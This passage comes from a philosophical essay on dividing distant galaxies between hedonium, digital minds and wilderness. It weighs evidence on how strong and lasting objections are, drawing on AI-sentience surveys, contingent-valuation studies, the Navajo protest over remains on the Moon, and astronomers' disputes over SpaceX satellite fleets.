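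The officials can count the campaigner's wish for wild galaxies without double counting, because an empty galaxy has no inhabitants whose welfare they have already counted. But if they count the welfare of digital minds, they would count part of it again by adding human sympathy for the minds without also adding sympathy for the people who pay to protect them.

People may not know which of their values come from concern for others. Bergstrom considers a survey that asks how much a household would pay for 10% more whooping cranes. The question could mean how much the household would pay if the extra cranes depended on its payment alone, or how large a tax it would accept if similar households paid too. People who care about others will probably name a larger sum in the first case. Bergstrom thinks surveys should ask the second question, because it reminds people that others will pay too.

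### Not telling people

If hedonium can harm living people only through their knowledge of it, the easiest remedy is to keep them from learning about it. *Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls that would stop information from flowing from the outer shells to the inner ones, so that people nearer Earth would not know the stranger shells existed.

The author gives several reasons for this. Some people want to live in a recognisably human world, not in science fiction. Ordinary concerns might seem trivial beside cosmic-scale projects. Beings in distant galaxies might make offers or arguments that change what people near Earth value. The author worries that keeping people in the inner shells ignorant would be unjust, since by most measures life would be better further out. As a partial remedy, people could move outward when they died, if they would approve on reflection, or send a copy of themselves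 while still alive.

The plan works for someone who simply doesn't want to hear about hedonium, but less well for anyone who wants it not to exist. We can see this by applying Yu's numbers to the simple desire theory, giving an objection to hedonium a strength of 5 and a wish about knowing a strength of 3. If the builder goes ahead, a person who doesn't object to hedonium but wants not to know about it gets 3 with a firewall and −3 without one. A person who objects and also wants not to know gets −2 with a firewall and −8 without one. The campaigner objects but wants to know, so by this measure the firewall makes her worse off, giving her −8 instead of −2.

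The firewall would leave her much like Nagel's businessman. She would die content because people had kept her from learning that they had ignored what she cared about most. Judy's friends also hid the truth, but they hadn't wrecked her institution. A firewall would help the believer even less, since she thinks God's law is broken whether or not she hears about it.

Firewalls also suit people who haven't been born yet better than people alive today. News from other galaxies already takes millions of years to arrive, but the living would know about the hedonium because they had helped divide up space and had heard the builder's plans. To keep them ignorant, someone would have to lie to them or make them forget. A person could reasonably ask to forget, just as some patients ask not to hear a test result. But if others decided this for her, she would also lose any chance to vote on the plans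 or bargain over them. And if the builder had promised to make musicians instead, nobody behind the firewall could check whether he had kept his word.

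## How common, strong and lasting these preferences are

The gardener, the campaigner and the believer are invented, and the compromise depends on how many real people resemble them. Nobody seems to have surveyed people about what should happen in distant galaxies, or whether hedonium should exist. But researchers have asked Americans about banning sentient machines, and Americans and Norwegians what they would pay to protect birds and coasts that many of them will never see. Two recent disputes over objects sent into space also show what people do when somebody else's plans offend them.

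### Banning sentient machines

Most Americans with an opinion on the matter say they would ban digital minds. The Sentience Institute, a research group, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 58% that year and 62% in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66% support in the third wave, from late 2024, which questioned 1,099 adults who closely matched the census in age, sex, region, race, education and income.

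The figures don't show that two-thirds of Americans hold the strictest kind of objection, which a single galaxy of digital minds would violate, though a ban sounds that strict. They include people who only "somewhat agree" and leave out everyone with no opinion. If 20 people in a hundred had no opinion and 53 agreed at least somewhat, the published figure would be 66%. The figures also don't show what supporters would give up for a ban, so someone who would trade it for a few wild galaxies counts the same as someone who would never trade it. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) warns that people who support AI welfare in principle may not accept real sacrifices for it, and the same could be true of a ban's supporters.

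It is also unclear why people support a ban on sentient AI. In 2023, 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. If the same people answered the questions about respect and a ban, at least a third of them must have supported a ban and also thought sentient AI would deserve respect. The answers don't show how many supporters of a ban fear for the AI and how many fear for humanity.

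The typical respondent expects sentient AI within two to five years, so people answering these questions were probably thinking about machines they might have to live with. Someone who wants no sentient AI in her office or her government may not care what happens in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. If so, the builder can satisfy her while giving up little. Nobody has asked respondents whether distance matters to them, though, and she might say that it makes no difference.

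The numbers also change with the sample. In the same months of 2024, Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, the same questions, and only 57% supported the ban. The nine-point gap between these two samples of Americans is slightly larger than the whole rise since 2021. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* cites a poll in which 5% said some of today's AI is already sentient and an AIMS survey in which 19% did. It adds that a similar Sentience Institute survey, about factory farming, failed to replicate. All of the AIMS figures come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

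The evidence on hedonium is even less direct. Psychologists have asked people whether they would plug into Nozick's experience machine, which would give them any experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. Many refuse, which suggests that they want more from life than pleasure. But this is a preference about their own lives. Someone who would never plug in may not mind if his neighbours do, and he may mind hedonium even less, because it has no life outside the machine to give up. Similarly, someone who thinks it good to create happy people might want the galaxies filled, but that doesn't show how much she would mind if others filled them badly.

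### Eighty dollars for any number of birds

Surveys of what people would pay come closer to measuring the strength and form of an objection. In contingent valuation, researchers describe something that nobody sells, such as the protection of a forest, and ask people what they would pay for it. Analysts use the answers to estimate existence value and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, to appraise damage to natural resources.

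In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon hired a team of economists to test contingent valuation, the method the government was likely to use to claim damages. Kevin Boyle, one of the team, later wrote that the company did not influence what they studied or how. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes the team's best-known experiment, which was about migrating waterfowl that drowned in uncovered oil ponds. Wire nets over the ponds could save them.

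In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia completed a questionnaire about the birds. The economists randomly assigned each person one of three versions, which described the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, with about 400 people per version. They asked how much each household would pay for the nets through higher prices, and the averages were $80, $78 and $88. People offered only a tenth more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, whereas they would have offered $8,000 if they had valued every bird equally.

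Taken literally, the answers don't fit someone who thinks each further galaxy of hedonium is as bad as the last. But they fit two very different kinds of people equally well. One kind wants to save some birds and is nearly content once 2,000 are safe, much as a person might want one wild galaxy to exist. The other kind finds it terrible that any birds drown, and thinks 2,000 deaths almost as bad as 200,000, much as a person might find one galaxy of hedonium almost as bad as a billion. Suppose 200,000 birds are going to die and nets could save only some of them. Using the averages from the study, the two kinds of people would value the nets like this:

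| Birds saved out of 200,000 | Value to someone who wants some birds saved | Value to someone who wants no birds to drown |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | Almost nothing |
| 180,000 | $78 to $88 | $10 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $88 |

The $10 is the difference between the $88 that people would pay to prevent 200,000 deaths and the $78 they would pay to prevent the 20,000 that remain. A finding that people are insensitive to scale therefore doesn't show whether the compromise is safe, because it could support either the objection that is easiest for the builder to meet or one of the hardest.

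An adding-up test could separate them. Researchers would ask one group what it would pay to save 2,000 of the 200,000 birds, a second group what it would pay to save the other 198,000 once the first 2,000 were safe, and a third what it would pay to save them all. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, say that such tests are rare because they are complicated and expensive.

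### Answers that may not measure an amount

Both readings assume that the $80 measures how much people value the birds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that such answers are better understood as buying moral satisfaction. People feel good about contributing to a worthy cause, and they would pay about the same for that feeling whether the cause is large or small. If that is right, the answers express an attitude towards drowning birds, and multiplying them by a number of birds or galaxies makes no sense. They would not support any of the shapes that an objection to hedonium might take.

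Lopes and Kipperberg found thirteen explanations for insensitivity to scale in earlier research, and several apply to preferences about galaxies. People may treat a small case as a symbol of a bigger one. In one study, people's payments to protect a forest's biodiversity varied less with the amount protected when researchers added the label "natural park". A label such as "hedonium" or "wilderness" might have the same effect. Budgets may also limit people's answers, because most household spending is already committed. Someone who can spare only $80 can't offer more to protect more birds.

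Some insensitivity may come from judging one number on its own, since most people don't know whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot. When researchers told people in advance about all the amounts they would consider, the answers varied with scale. That favours the attitude reading, because a fixed value for birds shouldn't depend on whether people know the other amounts in advance. But the results of a study of giant panda habitat look more like ordinary satiation. People would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares, but at 200 hectares they would pay almost nothing for one more.

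People's answers also depend on how well they know what they are valuing. Those who use a natural place tend to respond more to its size than those who don't, and in one study, people valued biodiversity in their own two counties more than in a wider region. Since nobody uses distant galaxies, people's first answers about them will probably depend very little on how many there are. The biodiversity result also suggests that concern fades with distance, which would help the builder, but we can't infer from two counties and a region how quickly it fades over millions of light years.

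These surveys are least informative about the people most likely to break the compromise. Desvousges and colleagues excluded 350 of the 1,205 bird questionnaires. Of the people excluded, 206 gave no number, and 95 offered zero for reasons that suggested they rejected the exercise, such as that their household shouldn't have to pay. Excluding them makes sense for estimating a price, but someone who considers hedonium a desecration might well refuse to name a sum too. When the economists asked people to say yes or no to a particular price, they had the opposite problem. Some people keep saying yes however high the price gets, perhaps because they would pay almost anything or because they know nobody will collect.

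Researchers have occasionally checked hypothetical answers against real sales. Boyle cites three experiments with deer-hunting permits in Wisconsin, in which the hypothetical values were off by 25%, 33% and 0%, and a field experiment with strawberries, in which hypothetical answers and real sales gave about the same result. But people know what hunting deer and eating strawberries are like, and researchers can't check answers about distant galaxies this way because there are no real sales to compare them with.

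### Bigger oil spills and somewhat bigger payments

Many later studies do find that people will pay more to prevent a bigger harm. Lopes and Kipperberg surveyed 1,400 Norwegians in April 2013 about the Lofoten islands, off the Arctic coast of Norway. They told respondents that a ship accident would certainly cause an oil spill there within ten years unless the country took more precautions. They described a small, medium, large or very large spill, including how many birds and seals it would kill and how much shore it would soil, and asked whether the household would accept a particular yearly tax to prevent it. They estimated that the average household would pay 1,086 kroner a year to prevent a small spill, 1,418 for a medium one, 1,639 for a large one and 1,869 for a very large one.

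The payments rose at every step, but only the difference between payments for the smallest and largest spills was statistically clear. To compare studies, economists use scope elasticity, which divides the proportional change in payment by the proportional change in the size of the harm. An elasticity of 1 would mean every kilometre of soiled coast counted equally, and 0 would mean size made no difference. The Norwegian answers give 0.27. The same formula applied to the smallest and largest groups in the bird study gives about 0.05.

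The Norwegian figure depends heavily on how the analysts treated the data. They had dropped a quarter of the respondents because of the reasons those people gave for their answers, and putting them back weakened the result. Another statistical method lowered the elasticity to 0.08. Adjusting for how likely respondents thought each spill was raised it to 0.41. This last adjustment matters for galaxies because most people would probably doubt that anyone will ever fill a distant galaxy with anything. If they offered little to prevent it, that could be because they object only faintly or because they think it will never happen.

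If payments measure harm, people in the Norwegian results fall between two of the gardener's possible objections. More damage is worse for them, so they aren't like someone who minds only the first galaxy, but the harm grows much more slowly than the damage. By these figures, shrinking a very large spill to a small one would keep nearly all of the coast clean but remove only 42% of the harm (783 of 1,869 kroner). If people felt the same way about hedonium, the builder could give up most of his galaxies without removing half of the harm.

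None of this is settled. The economist John Whitehead (2024) defends the method against Desvousges and two co-authors, who had accused him of a dozen mistakes in a dispute about adding-up tests. He admits to one and says his conclusions stand. Lopes and Kipperberg take a middle position, arguing that failing a statistical test of sensitivity to scale isn't enough to make a study invalid. They also mention a study in which people's preferences about wolves changed direction, perhaps at some threshold number of wolves. Someone might likewise welcome a few galaxies of digital minds but oppose a universe full of them. That position resembles the demand that at least half of space stay as it is.

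### Ashes on the Moon

On 21 December 2023, Navajo Nation president Buu Nygren wrote to NASA and the US Department of Transportation about a private lander bound for the Moon. Two companies that sell memorials in space, Celestis and Elysium Space, had put cremated human remains aboard. The Moon is sacred to the Navajo, and in the Navajo Nation's *Statement on human remains to be sent to moon* Nygren called the plan "a profound desecration". His letter asked the government to delay the launch and consult his people immediately, according to the Navajo Nation's *Navajo President Buu Nygren asks NASA to delay January moon launch*, but it didn't demand a permanent ban.

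The Navajo Nation had also objected in the late 1990s, when it learned that a mission had carried the remains of the geologist Eugene Shoemaker to the Moon. NASA apologised and agreed to consult the Nation before authorising any more such missions, according to the Nation's *Navajo President Buu Nygren, Navajo Council Speaker Crystalyne Curley urge protection*. Native News Online reports that NASA didn't consult the Nation this time until the December letters arrived.

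The Navajo Nation got a meeting with federal officials but no delay to the launch. Covarrubias (2024), in *Navajo Nation voices concerns with NASA over human remains*, reports that Nygren met officials from the White House, NASA and the Department of Transportation on 5 January, three days before the launch. The government promised to consult the Nation about its concerns, but NASA said it had no control over other people's cargo on a commercial lander, according to *Biden Administration to Consult with Navajo About Human Remains on the Moon*. The chairman of Celestis insisted that the flight was a celebration. The rocket left on schedule, but the lander malfunctioned and never reached the Moon. The Nation's leaders kept pressing NASA afterwards, and Aerospace America's *Why indigenous tribes in the U.S. must have a voice* argued that the failure hadn't settled the issue, because other companies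 would try again.

The Navajo objection to putting human remains on the Moon is the clearest real case of an objection that hardly depends on amount. Shoemaker's ashes alone were enough to cause the first protest. But the case doesn't quite match that of an objector who can't tolerate even one galaxy of hedonium and so has little reason to oppose a second once the first exists. The Navajo objected again in 2023, even though NASA had already sent Shoemaker's remains to the Moon, and they seem to regard each new burial as a further wrong. Someone who felt that way about hedonium would keep objecting after the first galaxy.

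The Navajo objection may also be easier to satisfy than it looks, because it is about a particular place. *NASA responds to Navajo Nation's request to delay private mission* explains that the same rocket carried human remains into deep space, but Nygren's letter and statement focus on the Moon. In a later appeal, the Nation also asked NASA to protect other celestial sites, so the Moon may not be the only such place. A builder with a billion galaxies could still easily leave alone every object that has a place in anyone's religion. People could object on religious grounds to what he does elsewhere, though, since the believer's rule against artificial minds applies everywhere.

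We can't tell from this case whether consultation would have satisfied the Navajo, because NASA had promised to consult them and didn't. They then had less trust in a second promise. People asked to accept limits on hedonium in a galaxy they can't inspect would have similar reason for distrust.

### A million satellites

Early in the dispute over satellites, astronomers won a concession that worked fairly well. When the rocket company SpaceX started launching its Starlink internet satellites in 2019, astronomers feared they would ruin observations. After talks with astronomers, SpaceX used less reflective materials and tilted the solar panels away from Earth. The newer satellites are only slightly brighter than the International Astronomical Union recommends. In *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, the astronomer John Barentine says the outcome "wasn't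 ideal for astronomy" but was far better than astronomers had feared.

In 2024 over a hundred researchers went further than some other objectors and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to halt launches of very large fleets and review their environmental effects. *Astronomers urge FCC to halt satellite megaconstellation launches* explains that satellites had been exempt from such reviews since 1986, when only a few hundred were in orbit.

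In January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch a million more satellites as Starmind, a network of orbiting data centres for AI. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC in March to reject the plan, and so did the satellite companies Viasat and Kuiper, which had commercial reasons to oppose it. The Royal Astronomical Society in Britain and the European Southern Observatory also filed objections. In *'This is really intolerable'*, an astronomer at the observatory says its Very Large Telescope in Chile could lose up to 10% of the pixels in every image, and up to 30% in some kinds of observation. The observatory now keeps its technical losses below 3%.

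The FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites on 25 November 2026. It said the project served the public interest and set aside environmental objections as outside its authority (KIOS, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*, 2026). Environmental groups replied that the law required a review (Conley, *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*, 2026). SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033 and all million by November 2040 to keep the whole licence.

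SpaceX promised to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, and the FCC thought this was enough to protect optical astronomy. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society credited SpaceX for its earlier changes to Starlink but was not satisfied this time, because the licence doesn't formally require the company to coordinate. The society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision.

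Unlike the Navajo, the astronomers care a great deal about how many satellites there are and how bright they are. They could tolerate ten thousand dimmed satellites but object to a million large ones. Their objection resembles that of someone who minds each additional galaxy that others use, except that they will accept the harm below some level. A firm limit on brightness or numbers might therefore satisfy many of them.

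But most of this tells us little about external preferences. The satellites would spoil the astronomers' own images, so they have a personal interest in stopping them. Data centres in Andromeda would not affect images taken on Earth for at least 2.5 million years. Some objectors also have wider concerns. Robert Massey of the Royal Astronomical Society, who was also protesting against a company's plan for 50,000 orbiting mirrors, called the loss of the night sky the destruction of "a central part of human heritage". But that heritage is the sky as people see it from the ground, so such objections should weaken quickly with distance.

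### Whether objections fade

If people get used to digital minds, a ban that would win a vote today might have few supporters in fifty years. So far, support for a ban in the AIMS surveys has instead risen, from 58% in 2021 to 66% in 2024, while chatbots went from a novelty to something many people use at work. With about a thousand people in each wave, chance alone probably wouldn't produce an eight-point rise. Pauketat and colleagues still advise caution about trends, and three surveys over three years can't show what will happen over decades.

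Comparing people at one time weakly suggests the opposite. In the Prolific sample, where support for a ban was lower, 64% had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the representative sample. But Prolific users also differed in other ways, such as being more liberal and less religious. Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate these influences on an index of caution about sentient AI. The representative sample scored 4.82 and the Prolific sample 4.51, and greater exposure to AI in films, news and the like accounted for 22% of the difference, or about 0.07 points. All the differences they measured together accounted for less than 8%, because some had the opposite effect. So familiarity may make people slightly less cautious, but something else explains most of the gap. People who are less worried about AI may also choose to spend more time with it.

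Experts expect acceptance to be slow and incomplete. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected forecasts from 67 experts, about 50 of whom answered each of these questions. Their median forecasts were that ten years after somebody creates the first digital mind, 60% of citizens will believe digital minds exist, 50% will favour basic protection from harm, and 30% will favour civil rights beyond that. They gave a 37.5% chance that digital minds' rights will become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics, though they disagreed widely. These forecasts are guesses, but they suggest opposition could easily last through the years when people divide up space.

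The disputes over space suggest that time alone does little to weaken these preferences. The Navajo objection was as strong in 2023 as it had been 25 years earlier. Astronomers grew less alarmed about Starlink because SpaceX made the satellites dimmer, and their alarm returned when it proposed a brighter fleet.

People on Earth will never meet the inhabitants of a distant galaxy, so they could get used to digital minds only at home. A woman who has worked beside a digital novelist for ten years may find it hard to say why there should be none in Andromeda. People are less likely to warm to hedonium this way, because it can't talk, has no history or friends, and would be no more familiar after ten years than on the first day.
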